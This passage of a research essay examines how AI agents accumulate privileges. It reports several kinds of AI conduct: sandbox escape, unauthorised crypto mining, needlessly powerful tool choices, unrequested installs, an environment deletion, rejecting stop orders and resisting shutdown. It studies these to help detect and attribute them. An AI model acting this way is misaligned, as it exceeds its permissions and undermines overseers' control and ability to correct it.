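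Parisel's alternative, *least autonomy*, starts with a map of such connections. One agent can influence another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The map includes a connection only if the two agents' permissions are far enough apart in the company's structure. The distance between two permissions is

distance = F ÷ 2^(2D + 1)

where D is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. The *effective autonomy* of an agent is everything it can do itself plus everything that agents it can reach, directly or through others, can do. A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans too great a distance, the company has approved every connection on the map, and no combination of agents gets around a required separation or approval.

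In Parisel's worked example, one agent handles wire transfers in the finance division and writes to a queue of signing authorisations. An agent in engineering reads that queue and also has access to a release manifest, which lists what goes into a new version of the company's software. The finance agent's own permissions span a distance of 0.055. Including what it can reach through the queue raises the span to 0.219, about four times as large but still below the example's limit of 0.5 for a single agent. The pair still fails because the finance agent can both influence the engineering agent and authorise that agent's access to the manifest.

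The theory's most useful point about privilege accumulation is that an agent's effective autonomy can grow while its own permissions stay the same. If another team connects a new agent to the claims folder next month, the reading agent's reach expands to include whatever the new agent can do. The automation and the other team create that reach, but to use it, the reading agent would still have to write something that changes what the new agent does.

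Parisel deliberately counts the worst case, and does not claim that an agent commands the agents it can reach. A payments agent that checks summaries against the original claims would be hard to mislead, but the map would be the same. The count can also be too low. It leaves out connections between agents whose permissions are close together, so influence could spread across a company through a chain of neighbouring teams without appearing on the map. Distance also ignores what an action does, so reading a file and deleting it are at distance zero from each other. The example is invented, and Parisel leaves testing the method's accuracy to future work.

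### What share of gains comes from automation?

The maximum that automation could acquire is a poor guide to how often systems come close to it. The retry experiments, outage reports, runaway bills and surveys of unused permissions all show that automation can supply more than a task needs. None of them measures how much of AI systems' gains comes from automation rather than from the agents' own choices, so they cannot establish which is the more common source of privilege accumulation.

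To measure how much AI systems gain through automation, researchers would need a sample of AI services chosen before anything had gone wrong. For each service, they would have to record every change in machines, quotas and permissions over several months, including what requested the change, what the agent had done beforehand and how long the gain lasted. They would also have to judge how much the task required, which no log records. Cloud providers have the records of machines and permissions, but the agent's operator or the company that made it usually has the records of what the agent did, so a study would need both sets of records.

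The identity on a request wouldn't always show whether an AI system's actions led to it. When a coding agent launches two hundred tests and an autoscaler rents thirty machines to run them, the log lists the autoscaler as the requester.

The answer would also depend on what the researchers counted. Suppose that in one month an autoscaler adds 999 surplus machines for an hour each, and an agent asks for and keeps one administrator role it doesn't need. Automation accounts for 99.9% of the gains by number but none of the growth in permissions, and the administrator role is probably the more serious gain.

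## What AI agents add through repetition and their own choices

An autoscaler can add only the machines its operators have configured it to add, but an agent that runs commands can also install software, edit permission files or order equipment that nobody anticipated. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents take more than their tasks require, and the rate depends heavily on the model and on whether its ordinary tools are working.

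### How often agents exceed their tasks

SysAdmin, the benchmark behind the example of the "auditor" account, measures this most directly. Azarm and colleagues gave each of seven models a series of ten jobs on a Linux machine, such as configuring a web server or repairing a script. The model had up to 25 turns per job, and at each turn it wrote a command and explained its reasons. All ten jobs took place in one conversation, and the model could see the names of the coming jobs and the results of automatic tests on its work.

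The researchers varied whether the instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether they included a notice that people would review its work for shortcuts. Each of the seven models did ten runs with both the threat and the notice, ten with neither, and ten with each one alone. Each run had ten jobs, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, acted as judge. It flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them. The threat had no consistent effect. The judge flagged 14 tasks with neither the threat nor the notice, seven with the threat alone, 15 with the notice alone and 15 with both.

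Azarm and colleagues then corrected each model's rate for the judge's errors:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₀ is the share of harmless tasks that the judge correctly passes, estimated at 0.996, and q₁ is the share of power-seeking tasks that it catches, estimated at 1. The judge flagged 6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's tasks, so its corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.996 − 1) ÷ 0.996, or about 5.6%, the highest of the seven models. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest, 0%, and the other five were between 0.3% and 1.5%.

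The corrected rates imply that more than half of the 40 cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of these seem to reflect confusion more than an attempt to gain resources. The model treated the list of upcoming jobs as permission to start them. In one run, it finished summarising a log and then installed two programs for a data pipeline that nobody had requested. Azarm and colleagues attribute such behaviour to hallucination and acknowledge that Gemini's rate would have been lower if they had scored hallucination separately. The model did exceed its task, but if it misunderstood the task, installing extra software is weak evidence that it wanted more resources.

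When Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell below the 70% threshold, it sometimes went back to repair earlier jobs and said it did so to avoid termination. The judge counted this as self-preservation, although an operator would probably have wanted those jobs repaired anyway. Opus never raised its own privileges. Across all the models, unrequested changes to the machine scored highest, averaging 0.024 on the judge's 0-to-1 scale. Resource acquisition averaged 0.009, and increased autonomy, which includes taking unneeded permissions, averaged 0.003.

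The judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of attempts that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The pattern remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same job, so it doesn't arise only because some jobs are both harder and more tempting. They treat the number of turns as a measure of difficulty, but some attempts may have been long because the model used turns on unrequested work. Within individual models, the pattern was significant for power-seeking only in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on hard jobs after four or five turns, which may explain its clean record. It also completed at most 43% of its jobs, while Opus completed 75% to 81%.

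The rates probably understate privilege accumulation. The researchers tuned the judge to ignore unneeded use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, although that behaviour is among the most relevant here. The models also seem to have had administrator rights from the start, so they had little further access to gain on the machine.

The reviewers also checked only some of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed. They found no power-seeking in a random sample of 51, looked at more with the same result, and assumed that the rest were harmless. With no misses in a sample of 51, the miss rate could still be as high as 5.7% at the 95% confidence level, or about 157 missed cases, nearly four times the number upheld. The additional checks lower this ceiling, but not to zero. In a separate test, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which a model was instructed to seek power, which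 shows that it catches blatant cases.

The benchmark used the same ten jobs in the same order every time, and developers have since released stronger models than any of the seven it tested. Its results are good evidence that these models rarely took extra resources in routine administration, but weaker evidence about other work or current models.

### Small chances over many tasks

Forty cases in 2,800 tasks is one in 70, but a working agent may do 70 tasks in a day. If each task has a probability p of producing a case and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one case in n tasks is

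1 − (1 − p)^n

The term in brackets is the chance that one task passes without an overstep, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n tasks do. With p = 1/70 and 100 tasks, the chance of at least one overstep is 1 − (69/70)^100, or about 76%. An overstep here is any case of the kind the reviewers upheld, which could be as minor as installing an unneeded program.

The calculation uses an average over seven models, but an operator will often use only one, so the table applies the formula to each model's corrected rate.

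| Model | Corrected rate per task | Chance of at least one case in 100 independent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

An operator who picked one of the seven models at random would have a 54% chance of seeing a case (the average of the last column), instead of 76%. Grok 4 Fast had no cases in 400 tasks, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would give a 53% chance of seeing a case over 100 tasks.

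Tasks in the same conversation aren't independent either, because a model that misreads its instructions once may keep acting on the mistake. For the same average rate, the operator then sees cases less often, but several at a time. Suppose an agent works in sessions of ten tasks, and each affected session contains five cases. An average of one case in 70 tasks means that one session in 35 is affected. The chance of at least one case in 100 tasks is then 1 − (34/35)^10, or about 25%.

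Dependence between attempts can also raise the chance that an agent gains resources or permissions, because an agent that fails may try something riskier on the next attempt. If the probability is 1% on the first attempt, 3% on the second and 9% on the third, the chance of at least one gain is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.91, or 12.6%, compared with 3% if the probability stayed at 1%. Gains can also outlast the task that produced them. If an agent saves a password in one task, it may still have it a hundred tasks later.

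### Loops that stop at the first success

Many automated systems repeat a job until a result passes some test. Such a loop can favour extra access even if the agent has no preference for it. Suppose a fraction x of attempts use access beyond what the task needs, and these succeed with probability b, while ordinary attempts succeed with probability a. Among the results that the loop accepts, the share that used extra access is

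x × b ÷ (x × b + (1 − x) × a)

Suppose an agent uses extra access in 5% of its attempts, and 90% of those succeed. On an easy job, where 80% of ordinary attempts also succeed, about 6% of accepted results will have used extra access. On a hard job, where only 1% of ordinary attempts succeed, the share is 83%. The agent uses extra access equally often on both jobs, but the loop discards failed attempts, which on the hard job include nearly all the ordinary ones.

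This is a form of joint escalation, because the agent has to produce the risky attempt and the loop has to select it. The effect grows if the operator reuses what worked. A company that saves the accepted script as a template starts the next job with the extra access built in. Training on successful attempts could have a similar effect on the model itself.

Tasks that no ordinary attempt can solve are the extreme case. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal security evaluation got around the controls isolating them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Part of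 this difference is expected, because an agent that has solved its task has less reason to discuss it. But an agent that keeps failing also has more time to try something riskier, and OpenAI lists the agents' reluctance to give up among the causes of the incident.

### Choosing the more powerful tool

An agent often has several tools that could do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when their ordinary tools kept failing, six of 11 models chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues cite this finding in their proposal for elastic least privilege.

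Each scenario in ToolPrivBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, has six simulated tools, any one of which can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. Three ordinary tools make the change through the company's normal procedures, and three powerful ones bypass those procedures, for example by writing directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent has up to five turns. Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

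The rates of over-privileged choices ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools more often after ordinary ones failed. It chose one straight away in five scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Training against harmful requests didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at over-privileged choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

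Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all the scenarios on eight models. For two small Qwen models, they also ran a version in which no tool failed. These two models used powerful tools in 6% and 8% of scenarios without failures, and in 63% and 57% with failures. The tasks and tools were the same, so the errors account for nearly all of the difference. The powerful tools never failed, so if an agent switched tools after each error instead of retrying the same one, the first tool to work was bound to be a powerful one.

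The benchmark's main measure excludes many of these choices because it only counts powerful tools used before the agent has tried every ordinary one. A powerful tool is still unnecessary after that point, since every ordinary tool works on the second call. Kimi K2.5 had an over-privileged rate of 18% in the rerun but used a powerful tool at some point in 87% of scenarios. This wasn't necessarily reckless, because the agent couldn't know that a second call would succeed, and a human administrator might also try a more powerful tool after three failures.

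The exact rates are also unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 55.9% in the original study to 12.9% in the rerun, and only three of the eight models exceeded 30%. But both studies found that tool failures make over-privileged choices more common in most of the models they examined. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, finds over-privileged choices across model families. It identifies a different mechanism, in which a model that has to change several items picks a tool with access to everything instead of using a narrow tool several times.

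Elastic least privilege depends on agents responding to the cost of access, and the rerun provides partial evidence on whether they do. The researchers labeled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19 percentage points, while labels with irrelevant information didn't reduce them in any model. With most models, though, the agent tried more of the ordinary tools and then used a powerful one anyway. Adding an instruction to prefer minimal permissions worked better than the labels alone. The largest model in the Qwen family then completed 51% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 19%. The agents had no budget to spend, so the costs were only information, and an enforced price might have a stronger effect.

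Caution can also leave work undone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an over-privileged rate of 1.5%, but it completed only a fifth of the scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure.

An agent gains no new permission when it picks a powerful tool it already has access to, but its choice can make a temporary excess permission last. For example, if an agent edits the database directly whenever the normal procedure fails, the logs will show regular use of that permission. A company that trims permissions according to logged use will then probably leave it in place.

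### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the behaviour when no one was testing for it. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (December 2025), describes what happened. Part of ROME's training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earns a high score.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach internal systems, as well as traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computing power to earn digital money. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a network misconfiguration or an outside attack, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across multiple training runs.

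The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had issued the commands that led to it. In one episode, the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address. The team also found that graphics chips assigned to training had been used to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks.

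Together, the matching times and the commands in the logs are good evidence that the agent drove the escalation, though the times alone could be a coincidence. This evidence doesn't show why the agent did it. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with the theory that AI systems will seek resources whatever their goals. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of training, which could mean that the agent wanted computing power or money as a means to another goal, or only that its tool use had unplanned results.

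The agent may have been mining in pursuit of a goal, since mining takes several coordinated steps and money has many uses. But the paper quotes no reasoning in which the agent connects mining with its task, and it doesn't indicate that the agent could have spent what it earned. If mining had improved the agent's score, reinforcement learning should have made it more frequent over time, but the team saw no clear pattern.

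Undirected exploration, which need not be random, fits these facts somewhat better. Language models learn from text that includes many accounts of intruders using other people's servers for mining, so a model that starts probing a server could follow the steps in those accounts without any plan for the money. An agent also tries many behaviours during training, and one that doesn't lower its score may persist for a while.

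A later social media post attributed to Alibaba gave a more mundane explanation. It said the model was working in an isolated sandbox, where it was assigned to investigate unusual processor use and simulated a miner to create something suspicious to find. This might account for one episode, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of real firewall alerts, several training runs and activity outside the intended sandbox.

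ROME may not have been the model responsible. The paper says the behaviour appeared while the team was generating example attempts at tasks, and elsewhere that the team collected such attempts from several models. But it also says the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, which would point to ROME. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to its questions. The team has since tightened its restrictions and created training examples in which the agent meets a security trap and takes a safe route.

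### Agents as operations staff

Some engineers now want agents to do on-call work, which means responding when monitoring software reports a fault. The engineer Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, proposes that agents respond first and contact a person only when they can't solve the problem. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases but worries about the exceptions.

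Hochstein argues that operations staff take actions to keep a system healthy, so an AI agent doing their job is a new and exceptionally complex form of control automation. The complexity is useful, because a controller has to be complex enough to deal with all the states the system can get into. An agent can read the logs and try something new, whereas a loop that restarts crashed programs can only restart them. But more complex controllers are harder for people to predict, and Hochstein expects stronger models to be even less predictable.

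Hochstein fears an incident that begins with a problem too difficult for the agents. They try to repair it and make it worse, and people get involved only after several failed attempts. The engineers then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still working. This is a prediction, and Hochstein has no example of it yet. Simpler automation has already caused similar trouble, as when Puppet restarted the autoscaler that Reddit's engineers had stopped. Those engineers could at least look up what Puppet would do next in a file they had written themselves.

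SysAdmin gives some reason to doubt that an engineer could always stop an on-call agent with an order. In some runs, the researchers interrupted a job with a security alert that told the model to abandon it and included a code from the model's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Opus wrote that a genuine alert would have come as a system message, and that someone must have stolen the code. Some suspicion is reasonable because attackers do send false orders, but the researchers had no way to send Claude a system message mid-conversation. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, so the low power-seeking rates exclude them, even though the benchmark's definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination.

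On-call work also combines the conditions that led agents to choose powerful tools. The agent starts work because something has failed, and its ordinary tools may depend on the broken system. In ToolPrivBench, infrastructure tasks had some of the highest over-privileged rates, including 46% for DeepSeek-v3.2. An agent that repairs faults without waiting for approval needs broad permissions from the start, perhaps including the right to change quotas and roles.

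Suppose an alert fires because the queue of unread claims is growing. The on-call agent restarts the claims reader, which doesn't help. It then raises the maximum number of copies from 50 to 500 and, suspecting a permission error, gives the service the Editor role. The queue clears and the alert closes. One of the changes may have solved the problem, or the surge may have ended by itself, but the agent has no reason to find out, so both changes stay in place. The next time a retry storm inflates the measured load, the autoscaler can start up to 500 copies instead of 50, all with Editor access, without further action by the agent.

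## How to tell agent-driven from environment-driven escalation

After an Amazon outage in December 2025, there was a dispute over whether an AI agent or its permissions were to blame. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the system ran in, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS reportedly gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes.

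Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, had failed, and only in one region. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool, which Amazon told GeekWire had happened outside AWS.

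Both accounts can be true, because the newspaper's sources explain why someone or something tried to delete the environment, and Amazon explains why the attempt succeeded. If both are right, either a different choice by Kiro or a role with narrower permissions would have prevented the outage.

Amazon's remark about other tools is true in that the role would have let them delete the environment, but it doesn't show that they would have. A script written to change one setting would have changed only that setting, however broad its role. To support the stronger claim, Amazon would have to give the same job and role to other tools and to engineers, and count how often each deleted the environment. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that is weaker than a direct comparison.

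The case also shows why it helps to separate gaining access from using it. According to the newspaper, Kiro got its broad permissions by working under an engineer's authority, as any other tool in its place would have, so the gain was environment-driven escalation. The deletion was Kiro's own choice, but it gave Kiro no new access or resources.

### Three tests

Three experiments can separate the agent's contribution from the automation's. For example, they could be applied to a case where a coding agent launches two hundred tests at once and an autoscaler then rents thirty machines.

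**The script test** replaces the agent with a fixed script that does the same job in an ordinary way, with the same work arriving from outside. If the thirty machines still appear, they didn't depend on the agent's choices. But if the script replays the agent's two hundred launches, the autoscaler will respond as before, and the test will wrongly indicate that the agent's choices made no difference.

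**The switch-off test** keeps the agent but turns the automation off, so that the number of machines is fixed and no program hands out roles. If the gain disappears, it depended on the automation. Together, the two tests distinguish the kinds of escalation:

| Gain with a script and automation? | Gain with the agent and no automation? | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Environment-driven |
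| No | Yes | Agent-driven |
| No | No | Joint |
| Yes | Yes | Either is enough, or something else caused it |

In the last row, for example, an engineer may have granted the access by hand in every run. The first row also needs care, because a script is only one possible replacement for the agent. Environment-driven escalation would occur whatever the agent's goals, so the test is worth repeating with agents that have different goals.

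**The usefulness test** helps researchers work out why an agent does something that brings it extra resources. They make the extra resource useless for the task in a way the agent can notice. For instance, they could make all the agent's tests wait for a single shared database, so that more machines save no time. If the agent then stops launching all its tests at once, it was probably doing so for speed. If it continues, it may have a fixed habit, may not have understood the change, or may want the machines for something else.

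If an agent stops taking administrator rights when they no longer help with its task, that doesn't show that its earlier behaviour was acceptable. The agent still took the rights when they were useful, which is the pattern instrumental convergence predicts.

### What it means to act for a reason

The usefulness test draws on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents causally, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

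A thermostat fails this test too. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Likewise, if extra copies of a program slowed the service down because they all competed for one database, a standard autoscaler would respond to the rising load by adding more copies. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known this, so Kenton and colleagues would count the autoscaler and its design process together as an agent, but not the autoscaler alone.

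They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adapt during training but not afterwards. This complicates the usefulness test for a case like ROME. Suppose mining cryptocurrency had raised the agent's score during training. A finished copy might keep mining after the reward was removed, only because nobody had retrained it. A researcher testing that copy could wrongly conclude that it valued the money for its own sake. Language models are harder to classify because they can also adapt to information in their instructions.

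The definition also gives a way to separate what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse on slippery ice, with cheese probably to its right. The mouse chooses its direction based on how likely it is to slip. If researchers make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the mouse still adapted, its position would matter to it for some other reason. The usefulness test applies the same method to machines or permissions instead of the mouse's position.

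*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a related way. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to act as it did if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants intending them to grow, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

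Researchers can therefore extend the usefulness test by giving the agent the resource in advance. Suppose the coding agent launches each test ten times. If researchers provide thirty machines from the start and the agent then launches each test once, the extra launches were probably a way to make the autoscaler rent machines. If it still launches each test ten times, the machines were more likely a side effect, perhaps of checking for tests that fail at random.

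Under this definition, an agent can't intentionally cause something that would have happened no matter what it did. The claims reader therefore can't have intended to gain its Editor role, because the automation would have granted it anyway. Intention also depends on what the agent believes, so a coding agent that has never encountered an autoscaler can't intend to trigger one.

Researchers can't observe an AI system's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent acts differently. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user medical help.

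The same method gave a strange result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence changed more than whether the translation would teach the user something, so the refusal doesn't show that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Tests on infrastructure can go wrong in the same way. Telling an agent that extra machines won't help may also suggest to it that someone is watching how many it takes, so it is better to change the system and let the agent discover the difference through its work.

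#### Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

These definitions give yes-or-no answers. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8, while chance gives it 0.5. The score is

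(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

In one of their experiments, the score for the intended goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. When many kinds of behaviour would reach a goal, reaching it is weak evidence that a system was aiming for it. Likewise, if the automation in a cloud account gives machines to nearly every program, we learn little about an agent's goals from the fact that it ends up with machines. If the agent's actions can't affect a gain at all, its score for that gain is zero.

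The score can't be calculated from past observations alone, because researchers need to run other behaviours in the same environment. It also depends on which goals they think to check, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean that the researchers measured the wrong thing.

### Can a gain be divided between causes?

Suppose researchers run the coding agent's job under four conditions and count the machines in use at the peak.

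| | Automation off | Automation on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 10 | 30 |
| Agent | 12 | 60 |

The job uses 50 more machines with both the agent and the automation than with neither. The automation alone adds 20 and the agent alone adds 2. The other 28 appear only when the two are combined, so most of the gain is joint escalation.

An operator might still want one number for each. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, averages over the order in which the causes are added. If the automation comes first, it adds 20 machines and the agent then adds 30. If the agent comes first, it adds 2 and the automation then adds 48. The averages are

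automation = (20 + 48) ÷ 2 = 34

agent = (2 + 30) ÷ 2 = 16

These shares add up to 50, but they don't mean that the agent caused 16 particular machines. The method splits the 28 equally because it treats the two sides symmetrically, and no experiment could check whether an equal split is right.

The split also depends on how the researchers count causes. Suppose the automation is two programs, one that requests machines and one that approves the requests, and neither adds any machines without the other. The 28 now divides three ways, and the agent's share falls from 16 to 2 + 28/3, or about 11, even though the agent did the same things and the company rented the same machines. A vendor could therefore make its agent look harmless by listing the automation as ten programs.

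When deciding what to change, it is more useful to know how many machines each change would save. Replacing the agent with the script saves 30, and switching the automation off saves 48. These add up to 78, more than the whole gain, because both savings include the same 28 machines. This double counting doesn't matter to an engineer choosing a repair, though it would if two departments had to split the bill.

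If the Kiro outage needed both the broad role and the decision to delete, the Shapley split is half each, regardless of who had the better chance to prevent it. I would therefore not use the split to assign blame. Reporting all four counts is more informative than reporting only the split.

Each condition also needs repeated runs, because load and agents vary. If the number of machines has a standard deviation of about 5 from run to run, 25 runs of each condition give the agent's separate effect a standard error of 5 × √(2/25), or about 1.4. An effect of 2 could easily be chance. The interaction has a standard error of 2, so an estimate of 28 would be very unlikely to be chance.

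### What the logs have to record

After a real incident, operators often can't rerun events and have to work from logs. These logs are useful only if operators have set them up beforehand to record who took each action, when, and what triggered it.

Each agent needs its own identity so that logs can show which one acted. Suppose an engineer and three agents share one access token, and the log shows that at 3:12 a.m. someone used it to give the claims service the Editor role. Even if the engineer was asleep, the entry can't show which of the three agents did it. Giving the agents separate identities the next day won't recover that information. Inherited authority causes the same problem. If AWS treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer, a log that recorded only the engineer's identity couldn't show whether the engineer or Kiro ordered the deletion. AWS has since previewed separate identities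 for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (December 2026).

When one program starts another, each automated action should carry a reference to the event that caused it, as well as an identity. With identities alone, an investigator could trace the thirty machines only as far as the autoscaler. The references let the investigator also trace the autoscaler's request to the waiting tests, and the tests to the agent's command.

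Evidence of an agent's role can also be lost when a person acts on its advice. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon said only one involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A command log would show only the engineer's actions. An investigator would need the engineer's conversation with the agent to find the agent's part, and also the old wiki page to explain the advice.

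According to Fortune (2026), Amazon also said publicly that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. This again explains what failed to stop the mistake, but the agent's bad advice helps to explain why someone made it. An internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the Financial Times reported that someone removed the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. An investigator should therefore keep the original records as well as the company's summary.

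Timing can rule out an explanation, since a cause can't come after its effect. It can also support one, as when ROME's team matched firewall alerts to the periods when the agent was running code. Such a match is weaker evidence if the agent was active most of the time. If an agent is active 60% of the time, an alert unrelated to it has a 60% chance of falling in an active period. For ten such alerts that are independent of each other, the chance that all of them do is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

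Even a perfect match can have a common cause. A sudden queue of claims might start an on-call agent and trigger an autoscaler at the same moment, so the new machines would appear just after the agent began work. The reference to the triggering event would point to the queue instead of the agent. Operators should also keep these logs where the agent can't edit them, along with the instructions and settings in force at the time, so they can attempt a rerun later.

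### Shutdown resistance re-examined

In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* used controlled changes of this kind to test whether unclear instructions could explain an apparent case of AI systems resisting shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems.

The researchers built a similar setup for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting problems until there were none left, then submit all its answers. On its third request, it learned that the next one would shut the machine down before it could submit anything. In 1,000 runs, it made that next request immediately only 7% of the time. The other 93% included harmless delays, such as trying to submit the answers early, as well as sabotage.

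When the researchers warned the model that a shutdown might come and that it must allow it, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, the model's written reasoning showed that it was still trying to finish the problems or save its progress. The researchers then told the model explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and told it to keep requesting problems. Compliance rose to 100%, and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with each of the last two sets of instructions.

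In another version, the shutdown order came only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even with the original instructions. This is close to a usefulness test in which the resource is continued operation, since the models stopped resisting once staying on no longer helped with the maths problems. Google DeepMind concludes that the setup gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though a mild preference for survival is still possible.

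In the comments under the post, one critic argued that this was the wrong thing to look for, because instrumental convergence never required a wish to survive for its own sake. It predicts that a model will avoid shutdown when shutdown would stop it from reaching a goal, which is what happened. On this view, clear instructions outweighed the reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find useful.

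One of the researchers replied that a goal the model takes from its instructions differs importantly from one it carries from task to task. If a prompt can supply the goal, it can also supply limits on how to pursue it. The critic answered that a model could rediscover in every new session that staying switched on is useful, and that this would be about as dangerous as carrying the goal between tasks.

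I think the critic is right about the result. The runs without a conflict suggest that the models resisted because staying on was useful, which counts against confusion as the whole explanation, though it played some part. Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where it didn't comply at once. After a warning, there were fewer such runs, and it did so in 89% of them. The researchers are also right that a motive is much less worrying if one clear sentence can override it.

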